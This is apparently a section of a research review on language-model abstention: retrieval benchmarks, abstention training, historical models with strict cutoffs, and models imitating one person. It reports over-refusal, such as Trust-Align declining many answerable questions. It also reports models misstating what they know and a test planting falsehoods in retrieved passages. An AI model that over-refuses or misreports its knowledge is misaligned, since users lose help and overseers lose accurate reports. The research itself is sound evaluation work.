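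Models may guess partly because they have extra text, whatever they searched for. In a comparison of 11 models, correct abstention fell from 56.8% with five passages to 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated searching. In a separate run with eight models, it fell from 58.5% with one passage to 49.9% with ten, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 54.7% to 72.2%. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) also reports that longer contexts bring in more irrelevant text, which makes answers worse.

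More elaborate searching had a similar cost. Thakur and colleagues compared several search methods on 12 models, always with five passages:

| Search method | Correct abstention rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Keywords and meaning (the default) | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Default, with rewriting and reranking | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Adding rewriting and reranking to the default setup lowered correct abstention in all 12 models, although few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant. In rewriting, a model turns the question into three short search queries, and in reranking, another model rescores the best 20 passages. Better searches probably return passages that look more like answers, even when the corpus has no answer.

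Searching more than once could help much more when answers are spread over several documents than in the Minecraft test, where further searches had little to add because the first had already found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of someone who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents may contain only the server's ID, so the system needs a second search to find the specifications.

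Repeated searching also doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to decline a question. MuninAI, a research assistant built by Fischer and colleagues, searched many times and still declined most questions whose source papers were missing. This may be because its reading component had to quote a supporting sentence or return "not found".

A small test on another bounded corpus gave more mixed results. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, built a system in which five language-model agents plan, search, compare drafts, write and check answers from 245 Korean policy reports. They compared it with a simple retrieval system, which refused the unanswerable questions but also about a fifth of the answerable ones. The five-agent system tended to hedge on the unanswerable questions, stating that evidence was missing but still offering related or speculative information. The test had only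 ten unanswerable questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models answered the Minecraft questions more accurately, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between size and correct abstention among the 20 models whose weights are public. Newer models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. Qwen3-Next, a fairly recent model with 80 billion weights, abstained correctly on only 13.0% of the unanswerable questions with one search, partly because it often answered that the new items didn't exist.

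In the 13 models with an on/off setting for extended reasoning, turning it on without retrieval lowered the correct abstention rate by an average of 14 points. It changed 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. When premise denials were counted as abstentions, the average rate instead rose by 1.9 points.

With retrieval, the six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points from reasoning and the other seven models lost an average of 11.6, so the overall average effect was close to zero. A builder who adds reasoning to a narrow model therefore can't predict the result from the overall average.

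### Models trained to abstain

The same test included three models trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B and 7B learned to answer only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1's developers trained it without documents, rewarding it for declining and for explaining what was missing. In the table, "before" means the Qwen2.5 model each one started from.

| Model | Correct abstention, before | Correct abstention, after | Answerable questions attempted, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
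|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% | 89.3% | 43.6% | 49.1% | 22.7% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% | 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |

Training Trust-Align 3B raised its correct abstention rate by more than 50 points, but it then declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The model it came from scored 43.2% on those 395, so many, but not all, of the refusals were over-refusals. Part of the problem is that Trust-Align's training taught it to decline whenever the documents lack the answer, while models tested on DeclineCraft should also use what they remember. Some of these refusals would be correct for a product meant to answer only from its corpus.

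Using its own prompt, Abstain-R1 reached 87.7% correct abstention and attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions. With the same prompt, the original Qwen model reached 75.7% correct abstention and attempted 75.9%. The training therefore raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3, a better tradeoff than Trust-Align's. Thakur and colleagues are less impressed, because Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained just as often without such training and attempted more of the answerable questions. But Gemini is a different and probably much larger model, so this doesn't show that the training failed.

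### A study in which models declined less

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that three models declined to answer less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any text in the prompt may make a model more confident.

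They also wanted to know whether models go wrong because the passages are inadequate or because the models misuse adequate ones. To distinguish these cases, they call passages sufficient for a question if the information in them allows a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because it could mean Paris, Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

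A tester can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, and a passage that supports a false answer still counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro do the labelling. It breaks the question into smaller ones, answers them from the passages, and then judges whether the passages are sufficient. It was right on 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had also labelled.

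The passages were insufficient in 52 of those 115 cases. The table shows how five models responded in these 52 cases, starting with the model that declined most often. Shares are rounded.

| Model | Declined | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 35% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 37% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 40% | 10% |

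Sufficient passages didn't prevent mistakes either. The same models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 25% of the questions whose passages were sufficient.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies found similar results when the retrieved passages were inadequate. Joren and colleagues' five models declined to answer 59% of these questions on average, and the Minecraft models declined 56%. The results differed mainly when models had no passages. The Minecraft models admitted ignorance on 17% of the unanswerable questions, whereas the three models that Joren and colleagues report declined between 34% and 100% of theirs.

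The type of question probably explains much of this. FreshQA, one of Joren and colleagues' question sets, asks about facts that change over time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question in it when given no passages. The wording of a question about whether there is an eclipse this year shows that a model's memory may be out of date, while the copper horse armor question contains no such clue. Thakur and colleagues had removed questions with words such as "new" or "recently" because these would have given the models a hint.

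The two studies also measure abstention over different sets of questions. The falls that Joren and colleagues report cover all questions, including those that the passages answer, and a model should decline fewer of those once it has the passages. The Minecraft results can be combined in the same way. With retrieval, the share of answerable questions that the models declined fell from 9.4% to 2.7%, while the share of unanswerable questions they declined rose from 17.1% to 56.4%. If a tenth of the questions had been unanswerable, the overall share declined would have fallen from about 10% to 8%, and retrieval would have seemed to discourage abstention. The overall share rises only when more than about 15% of the questions are unanswerable.

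A model may still answer a question correctly when the retrieved passages are insufficient, by combining them with something it remembers or by guessing between two options. On Joren and colleagues' larger question sets, leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages, so a model that declined all of these questions would have lost many right answers. DeclineCraft avoids this problem by asking about facts that neither the wiki nor the model should contain, though a model could still guess correctly.

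A high rate of declining without retrieval can't be the whole explanation. In seven of the 40 Minecraft set-ups, models declined more than 40% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval, and in six of those seven, retrieval raised the rate. The instructions may also matter. DeclineCraft's prompt gave models a sentence to use when declining, and the stricter prompt, which allowed answers only from the retrieved text, made models decline nearly all the unanswerable questions.

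### Questions that no search can answer

Some questions are unanswerable whatever the corpus contains. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable and half answerable, matched for similar length and meaning. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Some have a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and others leave out necessary information, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the state.

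The paper tested nine models with and without a tool that allowed up to ten Wikipedia searches per question. With the tool, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper reports these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, relative to the starting rates.) Much of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped by more than 30 points. The rate for the other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2's rose slightly.

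The direction is still the opposite of the Minecraft result, probably because the questions differ. A model can recognize without a search that a question about the winner of a future World Cup is unanswerable. Searching adds little to that, but it can return pages about the tournament that supply team names to guess from. Nothing in the wording of the copper horse armor question shows that it is unanswerable, so a retrieved passage that doesn't mention copper is more useful to the model.

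Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches a reasoning model, o4-mini, could make. Its accuracy rose most with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while abstention kept falling with further searches. Abstention improved when the results contained negative evidence, which presumably means text showing that the answer is unknown or the premise false. Few bounded corpora contain much of this, since a diarist, for example, is unlikely to note that they never recorded where their sister married.

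### Passages that someone has altered

Other researchers edit the passages instead of looking for natural gaps. For *RefusalBench* (2025), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer, then altered the questions or passages so that a model should refuse. They also built 1,506 harder cases with several documents each. They tested more than 30 model versions, each of which had to answer or give a code for its reason for refusing. Setiawan (2026) reports in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* that refusal accuracy was below 50% on the cases with several documents.

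Models refused more reliably in the Minecraft study than in *RefusalBench*, even though the study's stricter prompt came from *RefusalBench*. One reason may be that *RefusalBench* counts a refusal as correct only if the model also gives the right reason for it, whereas the Minecraft judge only checked whether the model declined. An altered passage can also look more complete than one about another subject.

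UAEval4RAG (Peng et al., 2025) generates six kinds of unanswerable question, including some about news too recent for the database, and scores a whole retrieval system on these and on answerable ones. According to Khoeurn and colleagues, its results show that changing a system's components shifts the balance between answering and declining, much as changing the search method did for the Minecraft models.

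Setiawan compared missing evidence with false evidence. The experiment used 1,000 questions from two public sets and three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. Each question came with five passages. In one condition, the passages included the answer. In another, all five were on related subjects but lacked the answer. In a third, one passage contained a planted falsehood. For example, a passage that named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song now named Anne Archer, and the other four gave no answer. Only 532 questions allowed a clean substitution, so the comparison between missing and false evidence uses those. (A fourth condition mixed good passages with irrelevant ones.)

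When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. With the planted falsehood, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason about the evidence before answering reduced the share of questions they answered only to 37.8%.

The altered passage is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition because it supports a plausible answer. The prompt asked the models to check whether they had enough information, and they did. A model would need something to compare the passage with to catch the falsehood. Setiawan used the model's own memory, making it decline when a confident answer from memory disagreed with the answer from the passages. This cut the answers based on false evidence to 13.3%, but it also made the models decline about half of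 the questions they had answered correctly from true passages.

A narrow model that only reports what its corpus contains can still answer accurately when the corpus is wrong. If a diary gives the wrong name for a singer, "the diary says it was Anne Archer" is an accurate report of the diary. Setiawan counts any answer in this condition as a failure, which is the right standard only for a model that is supposed to state facts about the world.

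### Training on what a model remembers and what it retrieves

Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral 7B to decline when its passages were insufficient, using Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With passages but no extra training, the model declined 11.8% of the questions. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that all had answers, it declined none, much like Pletenev and colleagues' model. When they changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of the examples, all with insufficient passages, the model still declined only 2.2% of the questions, and 74.8% of its replies were wrong.

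Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, consider both the model's memory and the retrieved passages. They ask the model each training question several times without passages, and count the answer as remembered if a large enough share of its replies are right. They then use GPT-4o to judge whether the passages support the answer. These two checks sort the questions into four groups, and for each group, training makes one reply more likely and others less likely.

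| Remembered | In the passages | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The right answer | "I don't know"; errors taken from the passages |
| No | Yes | The right answer | "I don't know"; errors made with or without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Errors; also the right answer |

In the last row, the training rejects even the right answer, because a model with no source for it could only have guessed. The copper horse armor question belongs in that row. If the passages are about Minecraft, the question about Colin Kaepernick's team belongs in the second row, so this training would teach the model to answer it from memory. A builder who wants the model to answer only from the wiki would have to change the second row.

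ERA also gives more weight to some training examples than to others. Two small classifiers estimate which of the four combinations a question belongs to, one from the question alone and the other from the question with its passages. Each divides a total of 1 between "the passages support an answer" (*s*), "they don't" (*n*) and "uncertain" (*u*). The conflict between them is

*κ* = *s*₁*n*₂ + *n*₁*s*₂,

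where 1 marks the classifier that sees only the question and 2 the one that also sees the passages. The preference part of the training then has the weight 1 + *γκ*(1 − *u*₂), where *γ* is a number the builder chooses.

Suppose the question-only classifier gives 0.7 to "support", 0.1 to "don't" and 0.2 to "uncertain", and the second classifier gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Then *κ* = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57. With *γ* = 1, the weight is 1 + 0.57 × 0.9, or about 1.5, so this example counts about 50% more than one without conflict. If the second classifier were very uncertain, the weight would stay near 1, which keeps the model from learning too much from unclear passages.

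Shin and colleagues tested ERA on three public question sets against Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that uses the same four combinations without the classifiers.

| Model and method | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DTA | 43.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, ERA | 62.2% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | 49.0% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 53.7% | 75.9% |

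ERA did better on both measures with Llama. With Qwen, it gave many more right answers but declined fewer of the unanswerable questions, so its higher combined score came from the right answers. If a model were trained this way on one person's diary, the first two rows would also be nearly empty, because almost none of the diary's facts would be stored in the model beforehand.

### When a passage prompts a guess

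Two further results help explain when retrieved text misleads a model. Thakur and colleagues removed the opening story from their questions, leaving only the question itself, such as "how many armor points does it provide". All ten models they tested then correctly abstained more often, with the average rate rising from 50.9% to 57.4%. The story about the rider and the fence gate had led the search to favour passages about horses and jumping. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one passage that the story was based on, which was relevant to the story but did not contain the missing fact.

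Among the questions altered with planted falsehoods, the models declined 82% of those that needed two linked facts but only 52% of those that mostly needed one, averaged over all the prompts and checks that Setiawan tried. Setiawan's explanation is that a false name often breaks the link between two facts, so the passage no longer makes sense as a whole. In a one-fact question, the false name fits the sentence as well as the true one did.

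A passage therefore seems most likely to make a model guess when it contains something that fits the blank in the question, such as a creature with a similar name or a singer in the right sentence. The model is more likely to admit it doesn't know when nothing in the passage fits, or when the passage covers the subject fully enough to show that the answer is missing. The list of horse armor omits copper but supplies four numbers to guess from, and the models' replies varied accordingly. A diary model asked where the author's sister married might well decline if it retrieved passages about dinners in Lisbon, but a passage about the sister's summer in Porto would be more likely to make it guess Porto.

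## Models trained only on old texts compared with modern models told to ignore the present

Nearly all the narrow models described so far still hold a general model's knowledge, so when one declines a question, a tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the answer or is withholding it as instructed. Models trained from scratch on old texts allow a cleaner test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes models trained only on Polish texts from 1800 to 1918, which have "no posterior knowledge to suppress". Such a model has no knowledge of radar to withhold, so if someone asks about it, the model can only admit ignorance or make something up.

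Two of the largest such models are in English. Levine and colleagues' talkie has 13 billion weights and a 1930 cutoff, and Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights and a 1913 cutoff. Nearly all of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library.

Talkie has an identically built twin that was trained on web pages instead, so comparing the two comes close to the fair test of breadth described earlier. Levine and colleagues found the two about equal on language and numeracy. The twin scored higher on knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues don't report how often either model answers that it doesn't know.

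### Surprise at later events

Researchers can check what a model is ignorant of without asking it anything. They show it a true sentence and measure how unlikely the model finds it. The model gives a probability to each token in turn, and multiplying these gives the probability *p* of the whole sentence. The surprisal in bits per byte is

−log₂ *p* ÷ (length of the sentence in bytes),

where a byte is roughly one letter of English. Each extra bit halves the probability. A 100-letter sentence at 1.2 bits per byte has a surprisal of 120 bits. At 1.6 bits per byte it has 160, which makes it about a trillion times less likely.

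Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on several historical models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Each historical model's surprisal began to rise around its cutoff. The surprisal of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the decades and fell slightly for recent ones. The table gives averages before and after each model's cutoff.

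| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, before | Bits per byte, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before chat training | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| TypewriterLM, before chat training | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

Llama, a general model, also has a cutoff, and its surprisal rises after that date by about the same proportion as talkie's. That figure is based on only 38 events.

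Some of the rise may come from new words rather than new events. Kocur put words from before and after 1918 into matching sentences. For the largest of the Polish models, loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words than on the earlier ones, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

These curves are good evidence that the ignorance is real, but they don't show that a model will admit it. A true account of the moon landing would surprise talkie. If someone asks talkie what happened in July 1969, though, it writes its own account, made of words it finds likely. (Whether an outside program could use surprisal as a warning is a separate matter.)

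### Recalling events

Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about the events. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year, then kept the 1,744 that a small modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and explain. Each question described an event and asked whether the model knew of it and, if so, what it was and when it happened. Under strict scoring, a reply had to give the right year and a correct fact that wasn't in the description. Relaxed scoring didn't require the year.

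| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before chat training | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after chat training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 training examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 training examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

No model in the study did better than talkie on earlier events, and none got more than 0.1% of later events right under strict scoring. TypewriterLM's 0.1% was one reply out of 1,168.

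The columns for later events measure leakage, so lower numbers are better, but they don't measure honesty. The question gave the models an easy way to say no, but the judge gave zero to vague, wrong or invented replies and would have given zero to "I don't know" too. Talkie failed on all 1,025 later events under strict scoring, but it might have declined every one or made up a story about every one. The same uncertainty applies to the roughly two thirds of earlier events that it missed.

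Nobody seems to have published the missing count for a model trained only on old texts. The closest study is *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared what models know about dated US financial facts with what they claim to know. It included three families of models with strict cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. These models had only about 1 to 1.5 billion weights and often picked the first option regardless of the question, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead. Accuracy was 25–30% both before and after the cutoffs, close to the roughly 27% expected from guessing. A model that hasn't learned the earlier facts can't show whether it would recognise the later ones as unknown. Qian and colleagues say the honesty of a large model with a strict cutoff remains untested.

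### How talkie answers

David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, has said that the model is basically unaware that its knowledge stops in 1930. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes the explanation that talkie has no system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and that such models are "not smart enough yet" to work out their cutoff by introspection.

Talkie's published replies are consistent with this. When a user asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie's answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. But its output also included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. Landymore reports that another user got a prediction of a world war in 1936. Talkie's description of 2026 included a Europe of a billion people and steamships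 that took ten days between London and New York, although by 1930 the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five days.

A wrong forecast isn't a confabulation, because people who ask about the future want a guess. Talkie also hedged its reply about war much as a careful writer of 1930 might have. Its answers are more revealing when a user mentions something absent from its training data as if it were ordinary. When a user asked about digital computers, talkie explained that they were people who calculate on their fingers, since "computer" was then a job. It had built a meaning from the parts of the phrase, much as general models do with invented medical terms.

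A handful of exchanges is too few to estimate a rate, and people tend to share the funny ones. But they do show that a model can really lack knowledge without admitting it. Breen notes in *Who does Talkie say it is?* that Talkie, when asked who it is, normally answers as a historical person or a member of some profession, rather than as a model with a corpus.

### Text from after the cutoff

An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936. The 13-billion-weight version contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but the program missed some documents.

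Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to the way libraries date periodicals. A catalogue may list a volume under the year its series began, so a journal founded in 1882 can add a volume about the Czechoslovak republic of 1918 to the training data. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably got in through the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Searching for later dates catches some of these leaks, but it also flags genuinely old text, such as a loan of 1908 that Kocur found with repayments scheduled until 1968.

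Leakage matters for a historical model's honesty as well as its faithfulness to the period, because the model sees only fragments of later information. The reply about Roosevelt named the right president but dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, when both were passed in 1933. TypewriterLM gave 27 November 1918 as the day Czechoslovakia became a republic, a month late. A small leak could prompt a historical model to guess, much as Fan and colleagues suggested a few traces of an obscure subject do in general models.

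### Modern teachers for old models

Levine and colleagues began talkie's chat training with questions and answers made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie to produce replies more like the ones Sonnet preferred. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

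They acknowledge that this brings in modern habits. Afterward, the 7-billion version wrote in lists, like a web article. This also complicates any test of abstention. If talkie often declined to answer, that might reflect Claude's preferences more than the old texts, while rare refusals might result from using a judge that rated helpfulness.

Luo and colleagues gave modern models less influence over TypewriterLM's chat training. Every reply had to come from an old document and use only words from the source passage or a short list of common words such as "the". Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand or so replies, and a version of TypewriterLM wrote the rest. The word limit keeps modern vocabulary out of the replies, but each question was written to suit a reply that already existed. On the second view, such training would teach the model to answer everything, but this is a guess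 because Luo and colleagues didn't count refusals.

### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a modern model to use only what people knew before a certain date would be much cheaper than training one on old texts. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this approach with three kinds of question. Some asked for a fact that had changed, such as who was president of the United States. Others asked what a word meant at a given time, such as "TikTok" in 2010. The hardest depended on a later event without mentioning it. For example, a model given a cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them had not yet happened.

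Across three models, the instruction worked on about 82.5% of the changed facts and 70.0% of the words, but on only 19.2% of the questions with a hidden cause. The models could leave out a fact the question pointed to, but usually failed to leave out its consequences. Models trained to reason did much better on the hidden-cause questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70%, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3.

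*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests two small additions to the prompt. In Self-Recall, the model first states its cutoff in one short sentence. In Question-Recall, it first writes a sentence of relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer to the questions with a hidden cause.

| Model | Instruction only | Told to think step by step | Both kinds of recall |
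|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Recall helped all three models, and step-by-step thinking halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. (They used only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff, so their figures aren't comparable with the 19.2%.)

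In another test, Asai and colleagues asked Llama whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs set zero to nine years before each event. The two kinds of recall together raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "No", which is a premise denial. A person in 1810 asked about the Battle of Waterloo could say only that they had never heard of it, so the test measures how well a model plays its assigned role, not whether it abstains.

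### Forecasts that give the knowledge away

Forecasting is a stricter test because a model can't score well just by leaving out a fact that still affects its probabilities. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 of the questions had been settled before the earliest model's cutoff, and the rest were settled after the latest.

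They scored each forecast with (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives to "yes" and *y* is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If the models could set aside what they knew, they should have scored about the same on both groups of questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections get so much coverage.

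The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues looked at questions settled in late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither could have seen. Question difficulty is a poor explanation for this reversal.

Reasoning models had larger gaps than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek-R1's success on questions like the Olympics one, but the tests measure different things. A reasoning model may be good at working out what someone in 2018 would have answered while its own probabilities still favour what actually happened, which its written reasoning wouldn't show.

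### "I don't know" from models that do

Qian and colleagues tested whether models admit they are guessing. For each of 2,226 facts, such as monthly inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions, they offered every possible value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts. In a separate test without these claims, it picked the right value for 76% of the 1,340 facts used to measure knowledge.

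When asked for predictions, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome 39% of the time. When told to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, it claimed this only 1% of the time, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. A tester who counted only these claims would have judged the instruction almost completely effective, even though the model still answered most questions correctly. Given the same instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know the outcome more often (46%, up from 37%).

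Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge really ended by finding where its accuracy dropped. This makes it possible to compare facts a general model could have known with facts it couldn't. No special date was given in this comparison.

| Model | Said it didn't know, before its knowledge ended | Accuracy on those facts | Said it didn't know, after its knowledge ended |
|---|---|---|---|
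| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 31% | 78% |

The second column may make GPT-5 look worse than it is, because someone can honestly say they don't know a share price and still recognise it among four options.

In the last column, which matters more here, three of these general models admitted ignorance of nearly everything after their knowledge ended, though none was trained on a bounded corpus. They may have relied more on a date they had learned than on a sense of what was missing. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, closer to its official cutoff of December 2023. Talkie's makers gave it no such date. If this explanation is right, the models differ because of what developers taught them about themselves, as the third view would predict, and a narrow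 model could learn the same things.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The builder gives the model a stated cutoff of December 2035 and writes questions about invented events. Training favours replies that events dated after the cutoff fall outside the model's knowledge, and that the knowledge base has no record of those dated from 2030 to 2035. In both cases it penalises confidently made-up answers. The same method could be applied to talkie with a 1930 cutoff. A simpler experiment would be to give talkie and its web-trained twin the same chat training, state the cutoff in their prompts, and count how often each declines questions about later events.

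## Models built from one person's writings or records

A research team collected most of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's work to build a model of him, and it came to about three million tokens. Talkie's makers had 260 billion tokens of old text, nearly 90,000 times as much. Three million tokens is far too little to train a fluent model from scratch, so builders of personal models start from a general one. Some fine-tune it on the person's writings, as Dennett's team did. Others leave the weights unchanged and either let the model search the person's notes and chats or describe a person, real or fictional, and tell the model to play the part.

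A model built from one person's diary can mislead people in several ways. If asked where the diarist's sister married, it may invent a place, such as Lisbon. It may also invent the diarist's opinion of a new railway that the diary never mentions. If asked how vaccines work, it may give a correct modern explanation in the diarist's voice.

These failures need different checks. A reader can catch an invented fact by checking a birth certificate or a letter. An invented opinion is harder to judge, because the user may want a good guess at what the diarist would have thought, as long as the model presents it as a guess. The answer about vaccines may be true, but it misleads anyone who takes it as evidence of what the diarist knew.

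### An imitation of Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a general model with 175 billion weights, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, with his cooperation. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. They put the same questions to the model and collected four answers to each, without selecting for quality. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer out of the five.

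The experts picked out Dennett's answer 51% of the time. The researchers had expected at least 80%, and guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts (48%). People recruited online, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were asked to pick out the answer of "the actual human philosopher". They were right 24% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing.

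The model did not copy its answers from the training texts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues searched the 3,240 words of answers for sequences of six or more words that also appeared in those texts. They found only 21, mostly stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as". The experts had often mistaken new sentences in Dennett's style for his own.

Some of these sentences expressed views Dennett didn't hold. One answer described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave it 1.2 for resembling something Dennett might say, while the online participants gave it 3.6 for resembling something a real philosopher might say. People who haven't read Dennett have the most reason to ask a model about him, but they would have little chance of noticing the mistake.

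Invented opinions aren't always easy to identify, though. When asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett answered that today's smart machines have none. Five experts chose that answer, while eleven chose one of the model's answers, that some existing robots probably do have beliefs. Dennett later said he wished he had added that chess computers are very limited agents to which one can attribute beliefs. The model's answer may have been closer to his books than his own was.

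The model also got facts wrong. One answer gave the publication date of *Freedom Evolves* as next year, although the book came out in 2003. The error probably came from something Dennett wrote before then, which may have been accurate at the time.

This experiment can't show how often the model would admit ignorance. All ten questions were on themes from Dennett's work, and the researchers discarded any reply more than five words shorter than his. His shortest answer was 40 words long, so they would have thrown out a plain "I don't know".

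An earlier paper on the project, *How far can we get in creating a digital replica* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022), includes four answers from the model on whether Dennett would say AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, roughly the felt quality of experience. Two answers were yes or probably yes, and two were no or probably no. One on each side began with "I don't know" but then gave an opinion. A scoring program that searched for that phrase would have counted two abstentions, but the disagreement among the four answers was a better sign of the model's uncertainty.

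Strasser and colleagues also point out that Dennett's works often discuss other philosophers' positions, which the model might attribute to him. Searching the corpus for a claim wouldn't catch this error, because the search would find the passage where Dennett described someone else's view.

### Knowing where the diary ends

A model that knows the extent of its corpus should be able to repeat everything it has learned about someone and then stop. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* They invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight short diary entries, and fine-tuned models on the entries as separate documents. They then asked a model to recall all of one diarist's entries in order.

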